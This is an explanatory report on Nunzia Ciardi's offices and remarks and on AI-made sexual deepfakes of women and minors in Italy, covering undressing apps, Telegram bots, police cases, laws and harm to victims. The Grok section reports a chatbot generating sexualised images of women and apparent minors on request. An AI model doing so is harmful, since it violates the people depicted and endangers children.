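# Nunzia Ciardi on sexual deepfakes of women and minors in Italy

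## Nunzia Ciardi's offices and public statements on AI

Nunzia Ciardi is deputy director general of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), the government body that protects the country's networks. She previously ran the Postal Police, the branch of the State Police that investigates online crime. Both jobs are relevant to the making of fake nudes and fake pornography from ordinary photographs of women and minors, a problem that has grown with image-generating AI.

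A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Many famous deepfakes are jokes about films. *Deepfake quali conseguenze e rimedi* (2022), an article in the law review of Rome's LUISS university, lists Nicolas Cage in films he never acted in, such as *Fight Club* and *The Matrix*, Jim Carrey replacing Jack Nicholson in *The Shining*, and a fake interview with Mark Zuckerberg. The software improves as it analyses more data, and the figures it produces move and speak so naturally that viewers mistake them for the real person.

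A sexual deepfake is a deepfake that shows a real person nude or in a sexual act without their consent. Undressing apps, or nudifiers, make them by turning a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Other tools can put a person's face into an existing pornographic video.

### The Postal Police and the ACN

Ciardi was the first woman to lead the Postal Police. Womentech's *Nunzia Ciardi*, a speaker's profile, puts the force at two thousand specialists, who work on cyberterrorism, online financial crime, child pornography, hacking and the protection of critical computer infrastructure. She became deputy director general of the ACN on 16 September 2021. The government had created the agency by decree that June, and a law of 4 August confirmed the decree. Ciardi also sits on the council of Women4Cyber, a European initiative to bring more women into cybersecurity, and is an ambassador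 for Telefono Rosa, an Italian association that works against violence towards women.

It matters a great deal which of the two bodies the victim of a sexual deepfake turns to. If a student finds a fake nude of herself in a group chat, the Postal Police can receive her complaint, try to trace whoever made or sent the picture, and report that person for prosecution. *Revenge porn*, by the Polizia di Stato (State Police), describes work of this kind under article 612-ter of the criminal code. Since 2019 that article has punished anyone who spreads sexually explicit images or videos, meant to stay private, without the consent of the people in them. Investigators identified the culprits in several cases, but the force admits that permanently removing the pictures from the internet is often difficult or impossible.

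The words "meant to stay private" fit a real leaked photograph better than a fake built from a holiday snapshot, since the fake nude never existed as a private picture. Since 2025 a separate provision, article 612-quater, has covered the spreading of harmful content made or altered with AI.

The ACN would not investigate the student's picture, because it is not a police force. At an event on AI that the news agency Adnkronos held around 2025, Ciardi said the ACN deals with specific sectors, such as the security of particular systems.

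The agency is involved with deepfakes through its supervision of AI products. Italy has made it responsible for overseeing the AI market and for compliance with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. According to FBK Magazine, published by the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, that decision has direct consequences for deepfakes because the Act requires transparency and labels for AI-generated content that imitates real people.

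Labels probably help most when the danger is that viewers will believe the fake, as with an invented speech by a minister. They do much less for the student, because a nude of her labelled as AI-generated would still be going round her school. The EU's ban on undressing apps addresses her case more directly, and it also gives the ACN duties.

The agency's documents and the academic work on it both suggest that its role is to protect systems and the public at large. ACN's *Relazione sull'attività svolta dall'Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale* (2026), the annual report sent to Parliament on 19 May 2026, places the law on AI first among the main new national rules of 2025. Mastrantonio (2026), in *Sicurezza digitale e governance nazionale*, describes an agency that combines resilient infrastructure, cooperation between institutions and public awareness, and that faces cyber threats, disinformation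 and the challenges of AI. A sexual deepfake of one person fits awkwardly into that role, unless it is part of a disinformation campaign or comes from a product that breaks the rules.

### What Ciardi has said about AI

Sexual deepfakes take up very little of Ciardi's public record up to July 2026. None of the eight statements that media and institutions recorded between her police years and that month is about them. The three from her time in the police are about children online and victims of online abuse. The five from her time at the ACN are about AI in general, training, cybercrime and attacks on essential services.

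The closest of the eight to the subject dates from 22 October 2019, when Ciardi presented a project against cyberbullying in parliament. She said that the Postal Police received "very many" reports from girls of "revenge porn", the common name for spreading intimate images without consent. The news agency ANSA's account of the event, *V.many girls report revenge porn* (2019), includes her remarks about the victims of such images but none about deepfakes.

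Ciardi used the word "deepfake" in a speech she gave for the ACN at the Women Economic Forum. Decode39, an Italian news site on foreign affairs, published the English text without a date. She refers to ChatGPT as already launched, so the speech was given after November 2022, and she describes the AI Act as something Europe is still working on, so it was given before the middle of 2024. She also says that recent years had brought "first the pandemic, then the conflicts", which may mean she spoke after the war in Gaza had begun as well as the one in Ukraine, but this is a guess.

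In the speech, Ciardi treated deepfakes as a problem of trust. She argued that AI blurs the line between what people make and what machines make, so people will increasingly wonder which they are looking at, and whether a piece of data or a product is real or a deepfake. She called this a future challenge of reliability. That fairly describes the problem with forged documents and cloned voices, but it leaves out most of what is wrong with a sexual deepfake, which can humiliate the person in it even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Nothing in the speech suggests that Ciardi had such images in mind.

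Deepfakes are only the first item in a fairly long list of risks. Automation could destroy jobs faster than retraining can replace them. Systems that learn from biased data may repeat the bias, and in a field such as medicine the accuracy of the data matters as much as the amount. AI that uses personal data creates a privacy problem. It is also hard to see how a system reached a given result, which makes it unclear who is ethically and legally responsible for it. Ciardi described this last difficulty as a concern about control and its loss.

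She then discussed superintelligence, meaning an AI so far beyond human intelligence that it escapes human control and takes over. She called such scenarios "almost science fiction" and said they did not align with her views. She gave no argument for this. She mentioned them because others often cite them among AI's disadvantages, then moved on to the advantages: relief from routine work, better decisions in companies and public health, safer roads, and earlier detection of network intrusions, although attackers use AI too.

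Ciardi's main claim in the speech was that the issue is the governance of technology, not its progress. She said that technological progress often guides society, and asked whether society should instead guide progress to maximize its benefits and keep the risk low. Her answer was that AI should support human decisions and never replace them, which requires rules on ethics and human values, along with transparency, education and training. She presented the AI Act as an attempt at this, since it sorts AI by risk and allows or opposes certain uses accordingly.

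She compared two news items to show how widely the uses of AI differ. The Italian Association of Pediatric Hematology and Oncology had presented four AI projects for more precise diagnosis and better treatment of children, while some humanitarian organisations were reporting that Iran used facial recognition to identify and persecute women without veils. She said nobody can cheer for or against AI on the basis of two such examples. The Iranian example is the part of the speech closest to sexual deepfakes, since both involve using AI on photographs of women to target them, though undressing apps make this possible for any private person and not just a state.

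Ciardi said that AI should not compete with human beings, but that countries will compete over AI because sovereignty and a strong place in world markets depend on it. She said that no country would step back from that race, and neither would Italy or Europe.

She took much the same position on 9 July 2026, at a conference in Rome on geopolitics and technology. OlbiaNotizie's *Cybersicurezza, Ciardi (Acn): "Fattore abilitante per esistenza stessa società digitali"*, a wire story from Adnkronos, quotes her as saying that she does not believe in deregulation. She said AI is so pervasive, and so capable of extraordinary results for good and ill, that having no rules at all is unthinkable. She asked for "agile and intelligent" regulation that contains the extreme risks of certain technologies without burdening developers with bureaucracy or holding back development.

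In the July remarks, Ciardi was more explicit than in the forum speech about wanting to spare industry and about extreme risks, though she did not name any. A ban on one kind of product, such as undressing apps, would seem to fit her principle well, because it would stop a specific harm with little burden on the rest of the industry. This is an inference, however, as she did not discuss sexual images in those remarks.

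Ciardi discussed protecting a country whose services depend on computers, naming health care, electricity, gas and water. She said cybersecurity is no longer a separate part of security but a condition for digital societies to exist, and that the threat is now "existential". She also called the ACN one of Italy's reference agencies for AI, and described AI as the crucial challenge of the day.

Her other recent remarks are similar. In June 2025, when the ACN presented its figures for 2024 (165 attacks a month and 2,734 victims, twice as many as in 2023), she described cybercrime as organised, transnational, hard to fight and highly profitable, according to Prima Pagina News (2025). In L'Opinionista's *Crescono gli attacchi informatici ma mancano i “difensori”* (2026), published on 31 July, she warned that attackers often target Italy's public offices, hospitals, companies and critical infrastructure.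 One would expect these concerns from her office, but they have limited bearing on someone who uses an app to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate, with no organisation behind them and perhaps no financial motive.

Ciardi promoted an event on women and AI, held at the ACN's headquarters on 9 June 2026. Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *No one left out of the code* announced it as the launch of a book of the same name, *Nessuna fuori dal codice*, on gender equality in AI, edited by Alessia Canfarini and Simona Rossitto. *Le sfide dell’intelligenza artificiale raccontate dalle donne. Le foto* (2026) reports that Ciardi spoke at the event but does not quote her.

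The themes of the day were mostly bias and access. *Let's help girls say "I can do it!"*, Fondazione Mondo Digitale's account of the launch, reports that women use AI 20 per cent less than men and attributes the gap to habits at home, lower self-esteem and lower pay. It comes close to discussing abuse only once, in the example of a woman whose partner shuts her out of their home automation controls, which endangers her independence and safety.

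### Advice to parents and young people

Ciardi's most practical remarks come from her years in the police. While head of the first division of the Postal Police service, she told Polizia Moderna, the State Police's magazine, that until recently the force had advised parents to keep the computer in a shared room or a passageway, partly so that children wouldn't spend long on it. That advice assumes a device that stays in one place, so it doesn't work for a phone that a child carries around.

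Later, as head of the force, she spoke during the pandemic at the launch of a children's book from Google. Polizia di Stato's *Le avventure di “Nonno Agenore” per un Web più sicuro* quotes her describing the internet as an "extraordinary opportunity" for the young. She said it had let them follow lessons from home and keep in touch with friends, but that they also had to get to know it.

By then she had written a book on young people and smartphones, which her profile lists in English as *Use Your Head with the Smartphone*. The Milan publisher Sperling & Kupfer published it in 2018, a year before article 612-ter made spreading intimate images a separate crime and seven years before the provision on AI-made content.

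In Polizia di Stato's *Polizia postale*, the Postal Police urge people to avoid sending intimate photographs or videos, because the recipient may misuse them, often for revenge, and because the devices themselves may not be secure. This advice comes from the force, not from Ciardi herself. It is sensible for real pictures, since an image that nobody sends is harder to leak. But it offers almost no protection against an undressing app, which needs only a photograph of the person with their clothes on, and most people have put plenty of those online or have friends who did.

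## How undressing apps are used, and the Italian cases

### From a photograph to a shared fake

Using an undressing app takes no technical skill. The user might start with a holiday picture from a student's Instagram account, or one a classmate took without telling her. The user uploads it to a website, a phone app or a bot (an automated account in a messaging service such as Telegram). After a short wait, the program sends back a version of the picture in which she appears naked.

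The program cannot detect what the clothes cover. The Inquirer's *A deepfake bot generated 'nude' pictures of over 100,000 women* explains that the program generates a realistic approximation of a naked body. The fake therefore doesn't show the student's real body, but a classmate who sees it on a phone may well take it for a real photograph.

A Telegram bot from 2020 gave away fakes that had a watermark or showed only partial nudity, then charged users to "reveal" the rest, according to The Verge Today's *Italian authorities investigating telegram deepfake bot nudes* (2020). Most of its source photographs came from social media accounts.

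Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025), two lawyers writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, describe a later service that also lets users change the person's pose or swap faces. On 1 October 2025, Italy's independent data protection authority ordered the company behind it, based in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The authority found that the company had no effective way to keep minors from using the service or to stop people from uploading photographs of children. The service printed "Fake" on its pictures, but so faintly that users could easily remove the word.

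The user may keep the fake, send it to a group chat, post it on a forum or threaten the woman with it. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, described Telegram chats in which members shared such pictures, voted for the best ones and held a contest. The service may also publish the fake. ASIS International's *Deepfake Bot Creates Pornographic Images of Thousands of Women* reports that the 2020 bot posted a daily gallery of new images in a channel with roughly 25,000 members. A user who meant to keep a picture private could therefore have exposed the woman to thousands of strangers.

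Xataka On's *Telegram's Other Big Problem Has Nothing to Do With Russia* (2024) cites a Wired investigation that found at least 50 such bots on Telegram, with more than four million monthly users in total. Some people probably used several bots, so the number of individuals may be lower.

### The Telegram bot and the Meloni videos

Ciardi was running the Postal Police in October 2020, when the security firm Sensity published its findings on an undressing bot it had discovered. *Automating Image Abuse* (2020), Sensity's report, describes the bot as a successor to DeepNude, a 2019 program whose creator had taken down its website, citing the likelihood of misuse. The bot was free, simple and usable on a phone, so it reached many more people than DeepNude had.

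By the end of July 2020, fakes of about 104,852 women were in public Telegram channels, and a limited number of the images showed people who appeared to be underage. The bot worked only on women. About 70 per cent of its users said they came from Russia or elsewhere in Eastern Europe. When asked about their targets, 63 per cent said private individuals they knew in real life, and 16 per cent said celebrities.

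Italian women were among the targets, but their number is not publicly known. Blitz Quotidiano, summarising the newspaper La Stampa, reported that show-business stars were the main targets, citing their 16 per cent share of the database. This looks like a misreading, since a 16 per cent share suggests that most users targeted a colleague, a neighbour or an ex.

Sensity gave its data to Telegram, law enforcement, and VK, the Russian social network where the bot had advertised. Neither Telegram nor VK had replied by the time Sensity published its findings. In Italy, the privacy authority publicly took up the matter by opening an investigation of Telegram.

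The Postal Police handled the other well-known case of those years. In June 2020 Giorgia Meloni, then a member of parliament and now prime minister, filed a complaint about fake videos and photographs with her face that were posted on an American erotic site. Working with foreign police, investigators in Rome traced the uploader of the videos to Sassari, in Sardinia, where officers searched the suspects' home and seized their devices. In March 2021 the force reported two men, aged 70 and 37, for defamation, according to Polizia di Stato's *Sassari* (2021). Both were also suspects in a separate inquiry into threats against a restaurant owner and defamation of the owner and a local newspaper.

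The case took much longer to reach a courtroom. Meloni testified in 2024, according to ThePrint's *'I can defend myself, others cannot'* (2026). NewsX reports that she sought €100,000 in damages from the two men, a father and son.

Police offices in Rome and Sassari, with help from abroad, identified two people nine months after the complaint. That is a respectable result against an anonymous uploader on a foreign site. But the police probably won't make the same effort for every woman in a Telegram gallery, most of whom presumably never learned that the pictures existed.

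Ciardi does not appear to have commented publicly on the bot, the Meloni videos or any of the Italian cases of 2025 and 2026. Her closest comment was her 2019 remark on revenge porn, made a year before Sensity's findings. ANSA reported that she added that the victims included men.

A 2020 police case already involved a mix of real and altered images. That June, the Postal Police reported three men in the province of Florence who had built a dating site from photographs stolen from women's Facebook and Instagram profiles. Officers had identified 179 victims by then. The Polizia di Stato said the men had altered some of the pictures and added comments to others, but did not say whether they had used AI. Most of the women had ordinary photographs placed in a sexual setting, and had neither posed for an intimate picture nor appeared in a fake one.

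### Mia moglie and Phica

Two scandals of August 2025 show how easily real and fake images get confused. "Mia moglie" ("My wife") was a Facebook group in which men shared private photographs of their wives and partners without permission. Phica was a forum that hosted stolen photographs of women, many of them famous, with sexist comments underneath.

The Facebook group had 32,000 members, according to Martina Semenzato, who chairs the parliamentary inquiry into femicide and gender violence. According to Prima Pagina News' *Foto di donne rubate* (2025), the Postal Police received hundreds of complaints from all over Italy about the two platforms and set out to identify the operators, the people who had stolen the pictures and those who wrote the comments. Photographs of Meloni and Elly Schlein, leader of the opposition Democratic Party, had appeared on Phica.

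Most of this material seems to have been real. "Mia moglie" was meant for pictures of the members' own partners, whom they could photograph at home. Phica's operators said the forum had existed for more than 20 years, which makes it much older than any undressing app. There were also fakes. Semenzato said that pictures of her fellow politicians were often manipulated, and Marina Terragni, Italy's ombudsperson for children, spoke in *Siti di scambi di foto e video* of wives, girlfriends and daughters alongside public figures whose images users had altered to make them pornographic. Neither mentioned AI when describing the altered images, and both descriptions would also fit cut-and-paste photomontages.

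Accounts of how Phica ended also differ. Its operators announced on 28 August 2025 that they were closing it and deleting "everything wrong", and claimed they had always blocked violent posts, child pornography and posts offensive to women. Il Sole 24 Ore's *New sexist site, from Barra to Ferragni stripped by AI* says that the Postal Police shut the forum down and that its alleged operator came under investigation. Both accounts may be true if the police acted after the announcement. Meloni told the newspaper Corriere della Sera that she was disgusted, and BlogSicilia's *Meloni "Disgustata da siti sessisti, la tutela della privacy è decisiva* (2025) reprinted her remarks on 29 August.

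Official statistics don't separate real images from deepfakes very well either. In 2025 the privacy authority received 854 reports about intimate material that someone had spread, or threatened to spread, without consent. The most common type was sextortion, in which a stranger threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim sends money or more images. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) describes the people who reported sextortion as threatened with their own intimate material, which suggests that most of the pictures were real. The total is therefore a poor measure of how common sexual deepfakes are in Italy.

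### Schoolgirls photographed in class

On 17 September 2025, as schools were reopening, the association Meter, which campaigns against child sexual abuse, reported the users of two Telegram groups to the Postal Police after finding 125 images of schoolgirls there. Somebody had secretly photographed the girls in their classrooms, and somebody, perhaps the same person, had used AI to undress them in the pictures. Carlo Di Noto explains in *L'IA usata per produrre CSAM*, a presentation for Meter, that the pictures then went into groups that trade child pornography.

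The number of girls is less certain than the number of images. Terragni, who backed Meter's complaint the next day, spoke of pictures of "a hundred and more" very young students, but the 125 images could show fewer than a hundred girls if some girls appear more than once. She called on the police to quickly identify the people in the groups. No arrest has been publicly reported.

Terragni also appealed to young people and parents not to share pictures on social networks that others could turn into pornography, and Autorità garante per l'infanzia e l'adolescenza's *Studentesse denudate dall'IA, Terragni* (2025) gives this appeal prominence. The advice is reasonable in general, but it would not have protected these girls, because whoever took the photographs was presumably in the room with them. A girl with no social media account was just as exposed as the others.

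Meter's other figures combine real and artificial material. Between December 2024 and May 2025 it reported 507 groups on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for sharing child sexual abuse images of both kinds. In June 2025 the association warned that paedophiles were altering innocent photographs of children so realistically that the results were hard to tell from real pictures (Dovico, 2025, *La denuncia di Meter*). If so, the groups' members may not always know which kind they are trading.

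More recent national figures need the same caution. *Nella perversa rete italiana dei pedofili digitali* (Gazzanni, 2026), a November article in the magazine Panorama, reports more than 8,200 child victims in Italy and a boom in AI-generated images. These are separate facts, so the 8,200 figure cannot safely be read as a count of children in deepfakes.

### Two sites with fakes of famous women

In late October 2025, the journalist Francesca Barra announced that she had found AI-made nudes of herself on a forum called Social Media Girls. The forum had one section for undressing anybody and another for Italian celebrities. The celebrity section had 46 pages of pictures of women in television studios, at the beach or at the stadium, altered with AI to make them appear naked. The women included the influencer Chiara Ferragni, the actress Sophia Loren and the politician Maria Elena Boschi. Some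 of the images were a year old. To join, users only had to declare that they were adults.

The figures for this case come from the writer Selvaggia Lucarelli, another of the women in the pictures. She counted more than 50 well-known Italians and said the forum had over seven million members, with tens of thousands active at any time. The seven million covers the whole forum, so we can't infer from it how many people looked at the Italian pages. Lucarelli also criticised Barra for naming the site, which she thought could only spread the pictures further. They also disagreed about how serious the matter was. Barra called it violence, while Lucarelli said she had not been terribly upset.

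The Postal Police began examining the forum, and Rome's prosecutors had opened an inquiry by 3 November, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Nude Images of Italian Women Spark Outrage and Investigation*. The case was an early test of the offence of spreading harmful AI-made content, which had become law only weeks before.

The Postal Police opened another inquiry that same October, into cFake, a site that published sexual images and videos of women from politics, entertainment, sport and culture. LaPresse's *Deepfake, oscurato sito che diffondeva immagini sessuali di personaggi noti* (2026) lists Meloni, Schlein, Ferragni, the singer Laura Pausini, the swimmer Federica Pellegrini and the diver Tania Cagnotto among the victims.

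Investigators traced the site to servers in the United States, and a court in Rome ordered it blocked in November 2025, about a month after the inquiry began. The order applied only in Italy, so it did not stop viewers in other countries during the seven months before news of the block came out on 13 June 2026.

cFake finally went offline after the Postal Police alerted the US Department of Justice and a US judge allowed American authorities to seize the domains of cFake and a related site. On 10 June, French police arrested a suspect in Nice, probably the operator of one of the sites, and seized cryptocurrency during a search. According to Punto Informatico's *Deepfake sessuali*, the two sites held thousands of AI-made images and videos. LaPresse says only that the material on cFake included AI-made content, so some of it may have been ordinary montages or real pictures.

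### Grok and the privacy authority's warning

The Telegram bots were special tools that users had to seek out. But around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's social network X, began undressing people in photographs at users' request. X already had a mass audience, so users could now request a fake on the same platform where others would see it.

The research group AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images generated by Grok and 50,000 user requests. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, published on 5 January 2026, the group reported that 53 per cent of the images contained people in minimal clothing, and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Two per cent of all the images, or about 400, showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger.

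The figures show that sexualised pictures were a very large part of what people were using Grok's image tool for. However, minimal clothing includes swimwear and underwear, so the 53 per cent is not a count of nudes. An AI model estimated the ages, and its youngest group included 18-year-olds, who are adults. The figures also don't show how many of the people were Italian.

On 8 January 2026, Italy's privacy authority warned users and providers of AI tools, including Grok, that digitally undressing people without their consent could be a crime and a serious breach of privacy law. Elvira Pollina reported for Reuters that the authority was working with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which takes the lead on X because the company has its EU operations in Ireland. The next day, AP News (2026) reported that Grok had restricted image generation after a global backlash. The Irish regulator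 opened a formal inquiry into X in February, according to Daily Sabah's *Deepfakes scrutiny grows as Grok faces EU privacy investigation* (2026).

Grok's retreat came under pressure from many countries at once, so it should not be credited to the Italian warning. The authority adopted that warning on 18 December, before the backlash. The official text, Garante Privacy's *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025* (2026), covers services that imitate people's voices and images in general, and the misuses it lists are fraud, defamation and impersonation. It does not mention nudity or name Grok or any other product. The authority seems to have already had a general warning, which it applied to Grok once the scandal broke.

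The warning was addressed mainly to people who use these services. According to the warning, they would probably violate data protection law if they processed someone else's face or voice without a legal basis and without informing that person. For the companies, it included only a reminder to build in safeguards from the design stage. The October order against the undressing service in the British Virgin Islands was much tougher because it required a named company to stop.

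### The images that Meloni republished

On 5 May 2026 Meloni, by then prime minister, posted on her social media profiles a fake picture of herself in lingerie, sitting on a bed. It was one of several in circulation, and she accused "some zealous opponent" of passing them off as real. She joked that whoever made it had improved her looks, but added that many other people, unlike her, cannot defend themselves.

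The picture is a borderline case because it is a deepfake and plainly sexual in tone, but shows Meloni neither nude nor in a sexual act. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Giorgia Meloni warns of 'dangerous' deepfakes* (2026) traced the post she had attacked to a Facebook user in Naples with 2,300 followers, who often published AI-made material. The images seemed to be gone from that page by the time its journalists looked, and the journalists reported no police action.

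Meloni republished the image, although Lucarelli had recommended the opposite in October. Far more than 2,300 people then saw it, but with Meloni's own clear label that it was fake. A head of government can probably withstand that exposure, but a student whose classmates are passing round a fake nude can hardly post it herself with a correction.

Meloni advised the public to verify before believing, and to believe before sharing. Like Ciardi in the forum speech, she treated deepfakes chiefly as a problem of deception. Her advice would have changed very little on cFake or Social Media Girls, because many visitors went there looking for fakes.

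## The harm to women and minors

### What Ciardi has said about victims

Ciardi said in parliament on 22 October 2019 that many victims of revenge porn do not speak out and that there had been several suicides, according to ANSA. The agency's report does not give the number of deaths or any details of the cases.

In 2019, revenge porn nearly always meant real pictures and videos, so we can't tell from her remark how often a fake would have the same effect.

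Before the 2019 law on such images, Postal Police experts told Polizia Moderna that revenge porn was growing fast and, like romance scams, was partly hidden because victims are emotionally involved and stay silent out of shame or fear of worse retaliation. In April 2020, when Ciardi headed the Postal Police, the Polizia di Stato added that victims suffer serious consequences when nobody can remove the pictures for good.

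On 5 May 2021, Italy's national day against paedophilia, Ciardi reviewed the force's work and said the overall picture was "unfortunately not positive". Ever younger children were suffering online aggression, including grooming (an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes) on social networks and gaming apps. Ever younger teenagers were also committing child pornography offences usually associated with adults.

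In *Giornata nazionale della lotta alla pedofilia*, Mecchia (2021) reports police figures that support the second point. The number of minors responsible for online crimes had risen by 213 per cent. Boys made up 91 per cent of them, and most were accused of spreading sexual images of ex-girlfriends, spreading images of abuse, or insulting classmates and acquaintances.

Ciardi also wrote an introduction to the Polizia di Stato's *#cuoriconnessi* (2021), a book of young people's stories for an anti-cyberbullying campaign. She named sexting (exchanging sexual messages or pictures), grooming, body shaming and cyberbullying as examples of the force's cases. She did not mention AI in this list or in her reported remarks from 2021, so the evidence on sexual deepfakes has to come from other people.

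### Whether a fake harms less than a real image

In October 2025, Francesca Barra found AI-made nudes of herself on a forum. She said on Instagram that such images damage dignity, reputation and trust. InTrieste's *Italy Opens Investigation Into AI-Generated Pornographic Images of Women* (2025) quotes her as saying that she thought of her children and felt embarrassed, and afraid of what they "might hear or read" if the pictures fell into the wrong hands.

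Selvaggia Lucarelli was much less upset by her own pictures on the same forum. She said this was because they were AI-made, and so similar to a photomontage, and she didn't think anyone else was terribly upset either. L'Unione Sarda's *Canalis, Barra, and Ferragni "undressed" with artificial intelligence* prints her comments next to Barra's statement, which contradicts her impression of how others felt.

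Both women have large audiences who will probably believe them when they call a picture fake. Their disagreement shows that reactions differ a lot even among women in a similar position, but we can't infer from it how a 15-year-old would feel.

Still, Lucarelli has a point. A leaked real video reveals something true and private about the woman in it, and often the person who leaked it was someone she had trusted with it. A fake reveals nothing about her body or sex life, and she can honestly deny it. If the main harm is that people come to believe something about her, a video that everyone knows is fake should do much less damage.

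One problem with this argument is that viewers often can't tell pictures made by undressing apps from real nudes. More than half of teenagers would not recognise a deepfake video, according to Meter findings reported in Startupbusiness' *The dark side of AI*. Meter's research included a questionnaire, so this figure may reflect what teenagers think they could do rather than how they performed on a test.

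Denying a deepfake is also difficult because the victim has to prove that something never happened. In April 2018, Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, first saw a 140-second video that appeared to show her in a sexual act. She knew that she had never made it, but thousands of people believed it was her. With a fake nude, the obvious proof would be a comparison with the victim's real body, which few victims would want to offer.

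More importantly, the harm goes beyond people believing a deepfake is real. A student whose classmates all know that an app made the picture still had no say in whether they saw her that way, and proving that it is fake does not give her back control over how she appears to others.

Someone may also save the picture without the correction and post it again a year later, when new classmates or an employer could find it. Some of the pictures on the forum where Barra appeared were already a year old when she discovered them. So a victim who has convinced everyone around her that a picture is fake may have to convince strangers later, at a time she can't predict.

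*Condivisione non consensuale di materiali intimi* (2025), an Italian article on the mental health of victims, describes a similar problem with real images. It argues that because a leak ruins their whole reputation, victims of leaked intimate images can also claim the right to be forgotten, which people usually associate with former offenders who want to leave old convictions behind. The article deals with pictures that victims had themselves shared with someone, but victims of fake pictures seem to have just as strong a reason to want old search results removed.

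Shame may work somewhat differently for the target of an undressing app. A person who sent a real picture may blame herself for having trusted the recipient, and others may blame her too. The target of an app sent no such picture, which ought to make it easier to ask for help. But people can be embarrassed without having done anything wrong, as Barra was by images she had no part in making.

The maker of a fake is often someone the woman knows, as with the 2020 Telegram bot, so the difference in betrayal is smaller than it first appears. More recently, AI Forensics studied 2.8 million messages from 16 Telegram groups in Italy and Spain over six weeks. Euronews (2026) reports that just under 25,000 people took part in the network, and that most of those who shared sexual content without consent were young heterosexual men posting partners, former partners or acquaintances. The finding covers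 non-consensual sexual content in general, so it doesn't show how many of the women appeared in fakes.

There is also an argument that deepfakes could eventually make real leaks less harmful. If anyone can appear in a convincing fake, viewers can't be sure they are seeing something private, and the victim of a real leak can say that AI made it. This might help against strangers, but probably less against an ex-partner's friends, who may recognise her bedroom. It does nothing for women who had no real pictures to leak and now appear in fake ones.

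Some of the damage extends beyond the person in the picture. ARTICLE 19 (2026), an organisation that defends freedom of expression, includes sexual deepfakes among the forms of online abuse that women journalists face. Such abuse often precedes or accompanies offline violence, and it can severely limit journalists' ability to report, speak and take part in public debate. A journalist may drop a subject to avoid more deepfakes, even if nobody believed the earlier ones. However, ARTICLE 19 considers deepfakes together with threats, surveillance and the publication of private data, so their separate effect is unclear.

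A fake probably spares victims some of the harm of a real leak, especially the exposure of something true. Victims still lose control and fear that the images will recirculate. Much of the Italian evidence is testimony or concerns real images, so it gives no good estimate of the size of the difference.

### Minors in sexual deepfakes

In September 2025, after Meter reported the pictures of schoolgirls undressed with AI, Terragni, the ombudsperson for children, said that turning minors into pornography is not a "minor" crime, according to the Autorità garante per l'infanzia e l'adolescenza.

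The number of children affected is hard to establish. The magazine Panorama gives a figure of more than 8,200 children in sexual deepfakes, but probably not all of them are Italian. Gazzanni quotes Meter's founder, Fortunato Di Noto, who put the number at 8,213 minors in AI-manipulated images and mentioned 115 groups and bots on Telegram and Signal. The magazine's introduction places these victims "in Italy", but neither Di Noto's quoted words nor Meter Association's *Pedophilia and Child Pornography* (2026), which first announced the figure, does so. Meter monitors material from all over the world, so the Italian share could be quite small.

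It is also unclear whether 8,213 is the number of children or of pictures. Meter attributes 1,121 pieces of content to Grok and calls this 14 per cent of the total, but 1,121 is 14 per cent of 8,213, the reported number of victims. Meter therefore seems to count one victim for each piece of content, so a girl who appears in five pictures might be counted five times.

Meter has published several such counts. Daily Compass (2025) reports the earliest one listed below, and *Anche bambini e adolescenti con foto in classe o in palestra trasformati* (Quero, 2026) reproduces Meter's announcement of the two September figures.

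| Period | Minors in Meter's count | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 2,967 | about 495 |
| All of 2025 | 8,213 | about 684 |
| September 2025 | 125 | 125 |
| September 2026 | 592 | 592 |

Meter presented the rise from 125 to 592 as a sign of a growing phenomenon, but warned that the comparison depends on its own monitoring. The 592 is below the monthly average for 2025, so either September 2025 was an unusually quiet month or the 125 covers only part of what Meter found then. The 125 matches the number of pictures of schoolgirls that the association reported to the police that month. The 592 minors came from Italy, Mexico, Spain and the United States, and Meter did not publish a separate number for Italy.

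Better evidence of growth comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks child abuse images worldwide. Berruto (2026) reports in *Un boom allarmante* that its analysts found more than 6,000 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025. That is nearly three times the previous year's pace. Most of the images showed girls and young children between seven and thirteen. These figures are global too, and they may include images of children who don't exist, since AI can also generate images of children from scratch.

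The suspects in Italian police cases include both minors and adults. In Rimini, a picture combining a teenage girl's face with a digital nude body circulated in chats and on social networks in 2026. After an investigation in mid-October, police reported another minor for making it from real photographs. In the province of Teramo, six teenagers used AI to create nudes of girls in their class. Near Treviso, the Postal Police arrested a 57-year-old man with 350 child pornography files on his computer, many of them AI-made.

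Teenage offenders were becoming more common before undressing apps spread. The Postal Police reported 150 minors to prosecutors in 2022 for serious offences involving child sexual abuse material, up from 20 in 2016. *La pedopornografia*, by the Italian children's rights network Gruppo CRC, describes them as nearly always boys, aged about 15 on average, who went looking for sexual material out of curiosity and ended up in informal online circles that traded illegal files. Ciardi described this trend in 2021. With an undressing app, a boy can now make the material himself from a class photograph, without having to find such a circle.

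The Postal Police (2024) found that most online attacks among young people involve children who know each other from school, sport or free time. An attack by a classmate is in some ways worse for the victim than one by a stranger. Every morning, a girl whose picture has gone round her school sees the people who made it and those who looked at it, and she can't easily avoid them in class even if she blocks their accounts.

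Meter lists blackmail among the consequences of fake nudes for minors, along with anxiety, guilt, isolation and fear. In the usual form of sextortion, the blackmailer first has to persuade a child to send an intimate picture. With an undressing app, he can skip that step and threaten any child whose photograph he has. The threat works if the child believes that parents or friends will think the picture is real, or will simply see it.

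The available figures on sextortion don't list these cases separately. The Postal Police handled 130 sextortion cases with child victims in 2022. The victims were mostly aged 14 to 17, and more often boys than girls. The number rose further in 2023, and the force said in its annual review that it was particularly concerned about those aged 15 to 17. The larger share of boys suggests that most of these sextortion cases are different from the school deepfakes, whose known victims are girls.

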